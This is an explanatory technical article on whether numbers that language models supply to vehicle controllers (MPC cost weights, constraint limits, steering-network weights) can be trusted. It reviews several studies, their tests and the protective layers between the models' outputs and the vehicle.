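# Can numbers written by a language model be trusted in a vehicle's braking and steering controller?

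## What the controller does and which of its numbers a language model can set

A vehicle controller is software that turns measurements of a vehicle's motion into steering, braking and drive commands many times a second. Adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and automatic tractor guidance depend on one. Engineers call the system it controls, which includes the vehicle and its actuators, tyres and delays, the plant. The controller and plant form a closed loop because each command changes the vehicle's motion, the sensors measure the new motion, and the next command depends on that measurement.

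Every controller contains numbers that someone has to choose, such as how sharply to steer back when the vehicle is 20 cm off its line. Engineers have usually found them by calculation, by trial and error, or with an optimisation program. Since about 2023 researchers have also tried language models, which are general-purpose AI models that read and write text, including numbers. The parameter set is the complete list of numbers that the language model supplies. Whether to trust it depends first of all on what those numbers do in the controller.

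### One cycle of control

*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) describes a controller that steers a research tractor. In each 0.05-second cycle, the controller receives the tractor's position and heading, the measured wheel angle, its own recent commands and the path ahead. It uses these to compute a number between −1 and 1, which represents a steering rate of up to 15 degrees per second in either direction. One cycle can change the requested wheel angle by at most 0.75 degrees. Starting from straight ahead, the requested angle takes at least two seconds to reach 30 degrees, where the controller caps it.

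The request then goes to the steering actuator, which does not respond for 0.45 seconds, or nine control cycles. This delay is called the dead time. After it, the wheels turn gradually, completing about 63% of the requested change in the next 0.75 seconds. The controller therefore always steers using a wheel angle that its latest commands have not yet affected.

The tractor in this example drives at a constant 1 m/s, so its control cycle doesn't include braking. A controller that also brakes follows the same pattern. It compares the measured speed with the target speed, or the gap to the vehicle ahead with the target gap, and outputs an acceleration, which is negative when the vehicle should slow down. The brakes add their own delay.

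Twenty cycles a second is enough for a machine that moves 5 cm per cycle. A car at 30 m/s would move 1.5 m per cycle, and controllers for road speeds generally run on shorter cycles, down to a few milliseconds.

### Three kinds of controller

The oldest kind is a feedback law, a fixed formula that multiplies each error by a gain. For steering it can be as short as

$$\delta = -k_y\, e_y - k_\psi\, e_\psi$$

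where δ is the steering angle, e_y the distance from the path, e_ψ the error in heading, and k_y and k_ψ are the gains. With k_y at 10 degrees per metre, a vehicle 20 cm to one side of its path gets 2 degrees of steering towards it. A matching law for speed multiplies the speed error by a third gain to get an acceleration. According to Oksanen, a law of this family steered a tractor by centimetre-level GPS in 1997, and commercial autosteering still typically uses a close relative whose gains come from trial and error.

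Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the fixed formula with a small planning problem that the computer solves afresh in every cycle. Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, use it on a one-tenth-scale car. Leaving out some extra penalties on the last predicted state, their controller looks for the commands u that minimise

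$$J = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \left( q_n n_i^2 + q_v (v_i - v_{ref})^2 + q_\alpha \Delta\phi_i^2 + \|\Delta u_i\|_{q_R} \right)$$

subject to

$$x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \quad x_i \in \mathcal{X}, \quad u_i \in \mathcal{U}$$

Here n is the distance from the reference line, v the speed, Δφ the heading error, and the last term penalises steering changes and acceleration. The function f is a model of the car that predicts the next state x from the current one. The sets 𝒳 and 𝒰 contain the permitted states and commands. The controller finds the plan over N steps that minimises the objective, applies the first command, discards the rest and repeats the calculation.

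The q's are cost weights. If q_n and q_v are both 1, the controller penalizes being half a metre off the line as much as driving half a metre per second too slowly. Raising q_n to 10 makes the controller give up a fair amount of speed to stay on the line.

A small neural network can also do the steering. The tractor's network computes

$$u = \tanh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,(f(o) - f(\bar{o}))\right)$$

where o is the list of inputs, ō the same list mirrored left to right, and f now stands for the network itself. Each hidden unit of f multiplies its inputs by network weights, adds up the results with a constant, and squashes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The subtraction guarantees that a mirrored road produces a mirrored command. The network has 253 adjustable numbers: 60 condense each piece of the path ahead, and 193 combine the result with the wheel angle, the requested angle and the last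 four outputs. One of the 253, the constant at the output, cancels in the subtraction and does nothing at all.

"Weight" thus has two meanings that have little in common. A cost weight expresses a preference, how much one aim counts against the others, and only the proportions matter: double every q in the formula for J and the cheapest plan stays the same. A network weight is a piece of the computation itself. Double all of those and the controller becomes a different controller. An engineer can read a cost weight and form an opinion on it, whereas in a network that an optimiser has trained, as Oksanen notes, nobody can explain why a single number has its value. (The 1997 tractor adds a twist. Its engineer chose cost weights, and a calculation turned them into gains before the tractor moved.)

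Language models have supplied all three kinds of numbers. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for instance, prompts a language model for a full list of cost weights as integers from 0 to 10. In weight-space programming, which Oksanen applied to the tractor, the language model reads and writes network weights directly, without gradient-based training.

### Before the drive or during it

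A parameter is set offline if someone fixes it once, before use, and online if it can change while the vehicle is driving. When a parameter is set offline, the language model may take minutes or hours, and engineers have time to examine the result. The language models in Oksanen's study wrote the tractor's network weights offline, and the network then steered without them. Baumann and colleagues use a language model online. It compares a snapshot of the car's recent motion, for example the last two seconds, with an instruction such as a request for a smoother ride, and adjusts the MPC if the motion does not match the instruction.

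Even online, the language model stays outside the fast loop because it is too slow. *LanguageMPC* (Sha, Mu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average delay of about 2.5 seconds per decision with GPT-3.5 in simulated traffic, and somewhat under 1.5 seconds with a shortened procedure for emergencies. At the tractor's rate, 2.5 seconds is 50 control cycles. A car at 15 m/s travels more than 37 metres in that time, so a steering correction would be based on an outdated position, and the error it was meant to correct may have changed sign. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but newer ones have not removed the problem, since they often reason for longer.

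Baumann and colleagues also object to direct control of actuators because language models have seen little training data on actuator-level commands and fit poorly with classical control methods. Both groups therefore run the MPC at its own fixed rate with the last numbers it received, while the language model revises those numbers every few seconds. Sha and colleagues concede that such a system may still respond too late to events that unfold in under a second.

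The split solves the timing problem but does not make the numbers more likely to be correct. A bad cost weight set online affects every plan until the next revision, perhaps 50 in a row, and a bad gain loaded offline stays until someone replaces it.

### Limits and evidence

Several words for limits and for evidence sound alike and do different work.

A hard constraint is a limit that every solution the controller accepts must satisfy, whatever the cost weights. The scale car's maximum steering angle is a hard constraint, so no value of q_n can produce an accepted plan that exceeds it.

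A soft constraint is a limit that the controller can break but is penalized for breaking, and a weight sets the size of the penalty. Sha and colleagues treat the distance to other vehicles this way, penalizing departures from the desired gap. If the weight is low enough, the controller will accept a short gap to better meet its other goals.

A bound is a fixed range that a number must fall within for the controller to accept it. A prompt that asks for integers from 0 to 10 creates a bound only if software rejects numbers outside that range.

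Testing means running the closed loop through chosen cases, in simulation or on the vehicle, and recording what happens. It gives direct evidence about those cases, but claims about any others need further argument.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds in every case a model allows, for example that the vehicle always stays within a set distance of its path. The proof does not cover a vehicle whose tyres or delays differ from those in the model.

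In the design of Baumann and colleagues, the language model can adjust the cost weights, the constraint sets 𝒳 and 𝒰, and the safety margin at the road's edge. A hard constraint in such a system protects the car if the language model sets a bad cost weight, but not if it sets a bad constraint, unless something else limits how far the constraint can move.

### Supplying numbers and giving commands

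*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, September 2026) tested language models on driving a car, which is a different job from supplying parameters. It connected four language models that can also read images to a 2022 Toyota Corolla at the start of a 127-metre course of cones in an empty parking lot. A model could request camera frames, stop the car, or send a motion command consisting of a direction, a steering percentage, a speed and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. The harness rejected requests above 3.5 m/s, and the measured speed never reached 3 m/s. A safety driver sat behind the wheel with a foot over the brake.

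Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation. Each score is the furthest point the car reached along the course while staying within 4 metres of the centreline.

| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49% | 100% | not needed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 9% | 10% | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 8% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 6% | 6% | 6% |

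One of the eleven attempts succeeded, and the safety driver ended the other ten by braking. Astra took 4 minutes and 44 seconds to reach the finish zone, on a course that the experimenters think a person would drive in well under a minute. The data are limited because each model had only one independent trial. The scores also depend partly on the width of the band used to measure them. Astra's first attempt would have scored 17% with a 3-metre band instead of a 4-metre one.

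The car kept rolling on its current command while the model worked out the next one, so delay was part of the task. The median time from a model's previous tool call to its motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for Astra to 22.2 seconds for Fable. When the car accepted a command from Astra, it had typically driven about 4 metres since the camera took the frame that the command was based on.

Even here, no language model controlled the actuators directly. The commands went to openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, which turned each requested wheel angle into a limited steering torque while a separate loop tracked the requested speed. The Toyota-specific software in that lower layer had a flaw: while the car stood still, it kept adding up the gap between requested and actual acceleration, then applied the accumulated amount once the car began to roll. On its third attempt, Sol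 commanded 1 m/s and the car reached 2.8 m/s.

That incident is closer to the problem of parameters than the cone-reading mistakes are. The command was modest, but the way the controller processed it made the car go nearly three times too fast. Parameters work at this lower level, where the controller processes commands. They have no time limit after which the car brakes, and they affect every command, including those for speeds and road conditions that nobody has tried yet. DrivingBench therefore provides little evidence either way about numbers that a language model writes into a controller. Its system was also very far from unchecked, since it had a speed ceiling and a driver who could brake.

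The controller uses a set of parameters, θ, to turn each measured state x into a command u = π_θ(x), and the vehicle responds with the next state. In the unchecked case, a language model wrote θ from a description of the vehicle and the task, and nobody has since bounded it, tested it, proved anything about it or placed a monitor beside it. The steering's mechanical stops and the tyres' limited grip still constrain the vehicle, but they would do so with any θ. The question is what anyone can conclude, knowing only where θ came from, about whether the vehicle will stay in its lane and stop in time throughout its operational design domain, meaning every speed, load, road and kind of weather for which its makers designed it.

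## Language models that choose gains and cost weights

Cost weights that suit one stretch of road can suit the next one badly. Tuning them by hand takes expertise, and repeating the work for every new situation would take a great deal of time. Sha and colleagues call a single set of weights for all driving scenarios impractical. Long, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-MPC*, put numbers on the difference. They fitted an MPC to recorded drives from nuScenes, a public dataset of urban traffic, and sorted the drives by rain, darkness and intersections. The best-fitting target speed was 6.44 m/s in some groups and 5.09 m/s in others, and the weight on keeping distance from the car ahead was 2.75 or 1.99. (The groups are crude. A rainy day away from intersections got the slower set, and a rainy night the faster one.)

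Passengers also want different things from a ride. A dizzy passenger wants a gentler ride than one who is late, and neither is likely to know what q_n does. A language model can turn a complaint in plain words into new numbers, so nobody has to tune a set by hand for each mood and each kind of road.

Four of the five systems compared below tune an MPC or a closely related controller, the fifth writes timed driving commands, and none sets the gains of a plain feedback law.

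### The first systems

In Sha and colleagues' 2023 system, GPT-3.5 selects cost weights, including the weight on keeping a safe distance, from a pool that engineers filled beforehand, so it cannot produce a new value. GPT-3.5 also marks which surrounding vehicles matter. The software sets the data for all the others to zero and the MPC plans without them, so a marking error could do more damage than a poorly chosen weight.

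Sha and colleagues simulated 25 scenes for each of five situations and compared the system with the same MPC on fixed weights. Across the 125 scenes, there were 13 collisions with fixed weights and three with the language model's choices. All three happened during emergency obstacle avoidance, although the paper's text reports no collisions for the system. This is decent evidence that adapting the numbers can help, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed. GPT-3.5 also suggested a steering angle and an acceleration for the MPC to stay close to, and no experiment tested the weights separately from these suggestions.

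Long and colleagues added a camera. Their prompt contains the front camera image, a short description of weather, light and road, and the recent motion of the car and the vehicle ahead. The first prompt of each scene also contains the fitted averages. The language model returns the number of steps the MPC should look ahead, three cost weights, one of which is always 1, a target speed and a target time gap to the vehicle in front. It does this about every 5 seconds, while the MPC computes a new acceleration roughly every 0.1 seconds. The system does not control steering.

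The language model's output affects braking. In one rainy scene in Boston, the model cut the target speed from 6.5 to 2.0 m/s as the car approached an intersection. Long and colleagues report that a car that kept the higher target would not have stopped safely before the line. A safe stop can therefore depend on whether the model's next answer is right and arrives in time. Llava 1.6, a small model that ran on a desktop graphics card, took 3.4 seconds on average to answer. GPT-4o took about 10 seconds, twice the planned interval.

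Across 303 recorded scenes, Llava returned usable numbers 99.7% of the time. When Long and colleagues left the weather and road description out of the prompt, the rate fell to 87.5%, or about 38 failed scenes. In some of those scenes, the output contained no parameters.

The safety measure was the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, with 1 second as the critical threshold. The smallest value was 1.03 seconds with the language model and 1.10 seconds with fixed average parameters and no language model. The language model's tuning did better in six of the eight groups of scenes, but the MPC stayed above the threshold without it.

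### From an instruction to new limits

In Baumann and colleagues' on-board system, a language model writes a correction in words when the car's motion does not match the passenger's instruction. A second language model call, in a module named MPCxLLM, then turns the correction into numbers.

The MPCxLLM prompt starts with the instruction, followed by the cost formula and a list of eleven tunable parameters, each with a minimum, a maximum and a default. It then includes a few hints, which the software retrieves from a store by choosing those most similar to the instruction. One hint is to set a low limit on lateral acceleration for a gentle ride, and another is to keep the maximum speed above the minimum. The prompt ends with the return format, a list of parameter names and new values, and the software passes the returned values to the running MPC. The printed parameter list mistakenly gives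 the weight on speed a default of 10, which is outside its allowed range of 0 to 2.

Two small language models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, fit on the car's computer. Baumann and colleagues trained them further on 150 examples written by GPT-4o. They judged the examples good enough to use, but acknowledge that nothing formally guarantees they are correct. They also compressed the models, which cut Qwen's response time on that computer from about 30 seconds to 5.5 seconds.

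The simulation tests used four instructions: stay far from the walls, hold 1.25 m/s, reverse at 1 m/s, and drive less jerkily. The best on-board model reduced the error by 52.2% on average. That comparison favours the language model, because the baseline is the same MPC on its default settings, which never received the instruction. When the task is to reverse, the baseline keeps driving forwards and has an error of 4.6 m/s, so almost any numbers that put the car into reverse reduce the error greatly. The compressed Qwen model, the kind that ran on the car itself, averaged a 46.8% reduction, and on the instruction to drive less jerkily it did slightly worse than the defaults.

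The failures are more useful for judging whether to trust the numbers. Without the retrieved hints and the extra training, Phi-3-mini did not complete the run in which it was supposed to keep the car away from the walls. When it was told to drive less jerkily, its numbers raised the acceleration error from 1.5 to 11.8 m/s². The MPC was running underneath the model both times. Baumann and colleagues don't report how many runs each figure is based on, and they advise caution with the absolute values because results vary between simulation runs.

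The physical tests on the one-tenth-scale car were demonstrations without error statistics. The car moved away from a wall, held a speed between 1.5 and 2.0 m/s, and backed out of a crash. The language model chose the right manoeuvre in the crash test, even though it described a sideways speed of about 0.09 m/s as high and the stored hints define high as 0.5 m/s. The compressed Qwen model was right in 87% of 1,600 test judgments about whether a car was following its instruction.

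### Does the MPC's guarantee survive?

Baumann and colleagues write that their design preserves the safety and constraint guarantees of traditional MPC. Other work on language models and MPC relies on the same idea, so the claim is worth checking against the details.

An MPC's hard constraints apply to its plans, and the real car stays within them only to the extent that it behaves like the vehicle model f. Five of the eleven tunable parameters are cost weights, which don't change the constraints. The other six set the constraints themselves: the largest lateral acceleration, the smallest and largest acceleration, the smallest and largest speed, and the safety margin at the edge of the track. Because the language model chooses these six, the constraints guarantee only that the car will stay within whatever limits the language model last wrote.

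Lateral acceleration shows how much this matters. The vehicle model in this MPC is kinematic, which means that the simulated wheels roll exactly where they point and never slide. Of all the items on the list, only the limit on lateral acceleration keeps the planned cornering speed within the grip of the tyres. Its default is 10 m/s², and the language model may set it anywhere from 0 to 20. The fastest permitted speed in a bend of radius r is

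$$v_{max} = \sqrt{a_{lat,max}\, r}$$

For a radius of 2.5 metres, this gives 5 m/s at the default and 7.1 m/s at the upper end of 20 m/s². But 20 m/s² is about twice the acceleration of gravity, more than ordinary tyres can hold. A car taking the bend at 7.1 m/s would slide off it even though its controller's plans satisfied every constraint. The track margin, 0.45 metres by default, has the same weakness, because a value of zero would leave no room for the width of the car.

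Limits can also contradict one another. In the printed example of an MPCxLLM response to an instruction to reverse, the response sets both the minimum and maximum speed to −1 m/s and caps what appears to be the rate of change of speed at −1. If the parameter names mean what they suggest, the car has to hold exactly −1 m/s while its speed keeps falling, which no plan can do. The response also allows the steering angle to change in only one direction. Baumann and colleagues present the response as an illustration of the module at work and describe no check for contradictory limits.

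In the crash test on the real car, the language model set both the minimum and maximum speed to +1.5 m/s while the car was rolling slowly backwards, despite the stored hint that the maximum should always be higher than the minimum. A car moving backwards cannot satisfy that limit in the first step of any plan. The car still drove off as intended, so the software must have relaxed the limit or applied a plan that broke it. The speed limits were therefore probably not hard constraints in practice.

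The claim is partly right. The maximum steering angle is not on the list, and engineers could also freeze the other six limits and leave only the cost weights adjustable. That would give real but narrow protection, because the formulation does not include other road users and a plan can stay within every limit and still be a bad way to drive.

### Integers from 0 to 10

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, from a group at TU Delft, gives the language model less freedom. It uses a relative of MPC called model predictive path integral control. Every 100 milliseconds the controller generates many random variations of its last plan, simulates each one and calculates its cost. It then averages them, counting cheap plans far more than expensive ones, and applies the first command of the average. Each plan costs

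$$S = \omega_t C_{tracking} + \omega_s C_{speed} + \omega_{st} C_{steering} + C_{control} + \omega_{soft} P + \omega_{hard}\,[P > \sigma]$$

P is the estimated probability of hitting another road user. The bracket equals 1 when P exceeds the threshold σ, which the designers set at 5%, and 0 otherwise. The term C_control contains two more weights, ω_a for acceleration and ω_str for the rate of steering. The language model can tune six of the seven weights but cannot change ω_hard, which is very large.

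The prompt explains each weight and includes a few rules, such as raising the penalty on leaving the lane centre when there are vehicles in the next lane. The software adds the current values, the user's request and a description of the traffic scenario. GPT-4o-mini returns four things in a fixed order: a restatement of the aim, all six weights as integers, the parameters that may have decimals (here only the reference speed), and a summary for the user without technical terms. The designers chose integers for the weights because language models break decimals into pieces in ways that cause errors.

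These integers do not go straight into the cost. The software divides each one by the average of all six and multiplies the result by a value that an expert tuned by hand:

$$\omega = \hat{\omega}\,\frac{\lambda}{\bar{\lambda}}$$

Here λ is the integer, λ̄ the average and ω̂ the hand-tuned value. If every integer is between 1 and 10, each weight stays between about an eighth of its hand-tuned value and four times that value. However, the prompt allows 0, while the description of the method starts the scale at 1. An integer of 0 for ω_soft would remove the graded penalty on collision risk and leave only the threshold.

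New numbers take effect only after the user approves the summary. This lets the user catch a misunderstood request but not a bad number, because the summary describes gentler turns and never shows the weights. The designers cite doubts about whether a language model's explanations match what it has done, and they rely on the user to notice problems and complain while the car is driving.

All tests ran in simulation on scenes from the nuPlan dataset. Eight requests, from "I'm feeling dizzy" to "We are very late, please be quick", produced weights that changed in plausible directions, but the resulting motion did not always match the request. The dizzy passenger got an average acceleration of 0.25 m/s² and a steering rate of 0.67 rad/s. When the same passenger felt better and asked for normal driving, both figures fell, to 0.22 and 0.62. "Be conservative" produced the same average acceleration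 as the request to be quick, 0.28 m/s². The paper still concludes that requests for comfort lower both figures. With one row of figures per request and no repeated runs, the differences may be due to chance, which would also undercut the claim that the system reliably does what the passenger wants.

The reference speed was barely tested. It ranged from 10 to 20 m/s, but dense traffic held the car's average speed between 3.1 and 3.6 m/s throughout. On an empty road, the same numbers could have produced very different driving.

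In a second experiment, the car had to let another vehicle pass on a ramp and then merge. One scenario description put safety ahead of progress. The other described a car that had already joined the lane, with a clear road ahead and no immediate risk of collision. When the controller used weights from the second description from the start, the car crashed while it should still have been yielding. When the designers switched from the first description to the second at the right moment, the car merged without a crash.

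| | Cautious description | Assertive description |
|---|---|---|
| Speed weight, relative to hand-tuned value | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Acceleration penalty, relative to hand-tuned value | 0.94 | 0.6 |
| Collision-risk weight, relative to hand-tuned value | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Reference speed | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Outcome | kept its distance, slow after merging | collision |

The ratios in the table were calculated from the published integers and the rescaling formula. In the set that crashed, four of the six weights equal their hand-tuned values exactly, including the one on collision risk, and the other two differ by 40%. These numbers would have passed any check of format or range. They suited the description, which was false at the time. It isn't certain that the language model's changes caused the crash, because there was no run with the original hand-tuned weights.

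The large fixed penalty, ω_hard, was in force during the crash and did not prevent it. Despite its name, it discourages plans that exceed the threshold but does not rule them out. It can also fail to discourage them. For example, if all the sampled plans exceed the threshold for the same length of time, the averaging gives them all the same penalty, which then no longer favours any of them.

### A validator that is also a language model

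Azdam, Doma and Arab (2025), in *ManeuverGPT*, put a checker between the language model and a simulated car. The task is a J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. One language-model agent adds detail to the request. A second writes throttle, steering, brake and reverse settings for each phase of the turn. A third, the Parameter Validator, checks these settings against safety and operating limits and corrects or rejects any that fall outside them. Throttle and brake must lie between 0 and 1, and steering between −1 and 1. After each attempt, the system feeds the error back in words, for example that the car overshot by 12 degrees, and tries again about five seconds later.

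Of 100 parameter sets, 86 reached the simulator. The share rose from 83% of the first 60 to 90% of the last 40. A turn counted as successful if it ended within 10 degrees of the target, and about 90% of trials with a sedan and 71% with a sports coupe succeeded. Sets that reached the simulator could still fail badly, with worst errors close to 180 degrees for both cars.

Azdam and colleagues also offer a theorem that the procedure reaches a feasible manoeuvre after finitely many attempts unless the user stops it first. The theorem assumes that the validator always keeps the parameters inside a safe set and that each round of feedback lowers the cost by at least a fixed amount. The second assumption contains most of the conclusion, and the trials don't support it, since the coupe's error kept jumping back above the limit in later attempts. The first assumption needs to be established because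 the validator is built from a language model and can misread a number just as the agent it checks can. One line of ordinary code can correctly compare a steering value with 1 every time. Azdam and colleagues concede that their system lacks formal safety guarantees and recommend combining language models with algorithmic checks.

### What stood between the numbers and the vehicle

| System | Numbers from the language model | Time per update | Tests | Layer in between | Tested without that layer? |
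|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues | Weights from a fixed pool, suggested action | about 2.5 s | 125 simulated scenes | MPC with soft constraints | No |
| Long and colleagues | Look-ahead, cost weights, target speed and gap | about 5 s | 303 recorded scenes, simulated control | MPC with softened limits | Only with a different task |
| Baumann and colleagues | 5 cost weights, 6 limits | 5.5 s per call | Simulation, number of runs not given; demonstrations on a scale car | MPC whose limits the language model can change | No |
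| *Language-Driven Cost Optimization* | 6 integer weights, reference speed | on request | 14 parameter sets in 2 simulated merges | User approval, rescaling, fixed risk penalty | No |
| Azdam and colleagues | Throttle, steering, brake and reverse for each phase | about 5 s per attempt | 100 parameter sets in simulation | Language-model validator with range limits | Partly, without counts |

Testing unchecked parameters would mean keeping the controller, removing every range, fixed penalty and validator, and loading whatever numbers the language model returns. None of these groups ran that test, so their good results reflect the language model and the protective layers together. A few comparisons come close to it.

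Long and colleagues included a baseline in which a language model planned the car's path directly, with no MPC. In two of the eight groups of scenes, its smallest time gap fell below the 1-second threshold, to 0.45 and 0.75 seconds. One plan required braking at 23.2 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. With the MPC in place, acceleration stayed between −3.5 and 3 m/s². The comparison shows what an MPC adds to a language model that plans motion, but not what it adds to one that supplies parameters. The MPC's limits on speed and command were also soft, so how strictly it enforced them depended on a weight.

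Azdam and colleagues compared their three-agent system with a single agent, which kept the error below 7 degrees in 52% of trials, against 76% for the full system. Without the validator, the single agent sometimes chose steering values above 1, and the car crashed immediately. This is the most direct observation in this literature of a language model's raw numbers reaching a simulated vehicle, but the paper doesn't report how often it happened. The single agent also lacked the division of labour, so the whole difference in success rates can't be attributed to the validator.

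Atsuta, Honda and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving*, use the language model only to name a driving task, not to supply numbers. Software then assembles an MPC for that task from parts that engineers designed in advance. If the new task is not yet feasible, the controller keeps the constraints of the old one and moves the vehicle towards a state where it can switch. They report success in every run of a simulated highway scenario. Their baselines also used an MPC, but gave the language model either no feedback or only a report that a task was infeasible, and often violated safety constraints.

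## Language models that write the weights of a steering network

A cost weight affects the wheels only through an optimiser, which keeps the steering within the car's maximum angle whatever the weight is. The tractor's network outputs the steering command directly, with no optimiser in between, so writing its 253 numbers amounts to writing the controller.

A training program normally writes a neural network's weights. It runs the network, measures the result, calculates which way each weight should move (the gradient) and moves them all slightly, repeating this millions of times. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which a language model wrote the weights instead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read other networks' weights and a plain-language description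 of what each network should do, then wrote new weights without using gradients.

### The MIT experiments

In one of the group's eight experiments, a network with 171,664 weights controlled a car in Kinetix, a simulated physics environment, and was failing. Astra repaired the network in a single reply, without tools, by changing about 6,000 of the weights (3.5%).

Other experiments started from a network whose weights were all zero. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated some of this work at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They report that Astra's original network for a miniature version of the video game Breakout scored 517 points. A network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning. That baseline was probably weak, since another group has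 reported about 679 points with well-tuned PPO, though its set-up may have differed.

The most widely reported result concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tended to repeat itself until it ran out of room to answer. Astra, which had a Python workspace for this task and could look at Qwen's answers to practice problems, traced the repetition to two layers. It changed 131,072 of roughly 800 million weights, after which Qwen's score on a maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, also describes a less successful test on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in loops. Gemma did not improve significantly, because its ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove.

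Takehi and colleagues call their results very early. They say that editing removed an obstacle that had hidden an existing ability, but could not add a missing ability. Most of the experiments were single runs, and Oksanen points out that none compared Astra with an ordinary search program on the same budget. Salloum and Ali later used the published logs to build an optimisation method that beat Astra's repair while running the repaired network fewer times.

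The limit on missing abilities matters for a controller. If a steering network was trained only with a quick actuator, it isn't clear whether a slow one is an obstacle that an edit can remove or whether handling the delay is an ability the network lacks. The MIT experiments don't settle this, because all of them ran in software and none involved a machine with a delayed actuator.

### A network trained for another tractor

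Oksanen tried this case within two weeks of the blog post. He started with a network trained with PPO on a simulated tractor with a 2.0-metre wheelbase and fast steering, which had a dead time and a lag of 0.2 seconds each. On that tractor, the network's average error was at most 1.4 cm. The research tractor has a 2.42-metre wheelbase, more than twice the dead time and nearly four times the lag. In simulation, the same weights failed on 352 of 512 paths with the research tractor, where failure meant going more than 2 metres off the path.

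Close to a straight path, any such network behaves like a simple feedback law, and the gains of that law can be calculated exactly from the weights. If one leaves out its response to its own last four outputs, the starting network amounts to

$$u \approx -2.40\,e_y - 6.81\,e_\psi - 2.00\,\delta - 2.36\,\delta_{ref}$$

where e_y (in metres) and e_ψ are the position and heading errors as before, δ is the measured wheel angle and δ_ref the requested one, with all angles in radians. The first two terms steer the tractor back to the path. The last two ease the steering off when the wheels have already turned or are about to.

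These proportions are wrong for the slow actuator. The requested angle keeps growing while the wheels lag behind it, so the tractor overshoots, and the correction also comes late. Engineers measure this with the damping ratio, which is 0 for a swing that never dies out and 1 for a return without overshoot. The starting network's damping ratio was 0.00.

Scaling all the gains together doesn't fix this. Multiplying the output by a single factor gave a stable loop only for factors between about 1.1 and 2.5, and the damping ratio never exceeded 0.32. The best factor still left 170 failures. A repair had to change the gains relative to one another, but no weight in the network corresponds to a single gain.

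### The task and the budget

Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received the same text and had no tools, so neither could run code or a simulation. The text contained the equations of the tractor and its steering, the meaning of every input, the steps of the network's computation, all the network's weights, its score and a recording of one bad run. It included an invitation to use control theory but no hint about which way to change anything. Every weight had to be between -10 and 10.

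Each session allowed 25 proposals. Software simulated every proposal on the same 64 paths and returned the results, with a recording from around the largest error. At the end, Oksanen took the proposal with the best score and ran it on 512 paths that neither model had received any information about. Each path was 60 metres long and consisted of ten straights and arcs, with curves as tight as 5.4 metres in radius and abrupt changes where they met. The score was

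$$J = \bar{e} + 200\,\frac{n_{fail}}{n}$$

where ē is the average error in centimetres (the root mean square along each path, averaged over the paths) and the fraction is the share of failed paths. Lower is better.

In four sessions, each model repaired the trained network once and wrote a controller into an all-zero network once. Each session took between 16 and 69 minutes of the model's time. The comparison methods were an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to all the weights and keeps those that help; PPO, which uses gradient descent; and pure pursuit, a classic steering law that aims at a point on the path a fixed distance ahead. That distance is the only setting to tune in pure pursuit, and it was set to 4 metres after 12 trials.

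| Controller | Simulated evaluations | Score J | Failures in 512 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | none | 190.5 | 352 | over 2 m |
| Repair by Astra | 25 | 7.8 | 0 | 87 cm |
| Repair by Fable | 25 | 9.4 | 1 | over 2 m |
| Repair by evolution strategy (median of 5 runs) | 25 | 15.4 | 1 to 28 | over 2 m |
| Repair by evolution strategy (median of 5 runs) | 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 to 9 | over 2 m |
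| Astra, from zero | 25 | 4.9 | 0 | 60 cm |
| Fable, from zero | 25 | 7.0 | 0 | 134 cm |
| Evolution strategy, from zero (median of 5 runs) | 1,000 | 257.9 | 512 | over 2 m |
| PPO, from scratch | 20 million steps | 3.4 | 0 | 130 cm |
| PPO, from the starting network | 20 million steps | 2.8 | 0 | 56 cm |
| Pure pursuit | 12 | 7.0 | 0 | 38 cm |

Both repairs worked, except that the tractor left the 2-metre corridor on one path with Fable's. Random search came fairly close on the repair when it had 40 times the budget, so the language models mainly reduced the amount of simulation needed there. When the weights started at zero, random search never got the tractor to steer. Small changes to a network of zeros have almost no effect on the output, because the signal is multiplied by small weights in each of four layers. The language models avoided this by working out a design first and then writing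 weights of a useful size.

Gradient descent was more accurate but used more simulation, though the difference may be smaller than the figure of 20 million suggests. The language model's 25 evaluations on 64 paths come to about 1.9 million control steps, so one PPO run used roughly ten times as much. The table reports the best of several such runs.

The controllers rank differently by worst error, shown in the last column, than by score. Worst error is what matters to a driver in the next lane, and pure pursuit, the oldest and simplest controller in the table, had a smaller worst error than every network, including the two trained with PPO. It never strayed more than 38 cm from the path. Fable's network from zero had the same average error as pure pursuit but strayed as far as 134 cm. Astra's network from zero was clearly better than pure pursuit on average but also had a larger worst error.

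All of these results come from one session per model and task, without statistical tests. Oksanen also developed the prompt during the two repair sessions.

### What the models wrote

Astra kept the trained network and multiplied groups of weights by chosen factors, changing 144 of the 253. Fable replaced the network, setting 227 weights to zero and writing its own controller into 25 of the slots. The prompt allowed either approach. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released while the study was in preparation, used multipliers as Astra had. An engineer who doesn't specify whether to keep the old controller therefore can't predict which kind of repair a model will return.

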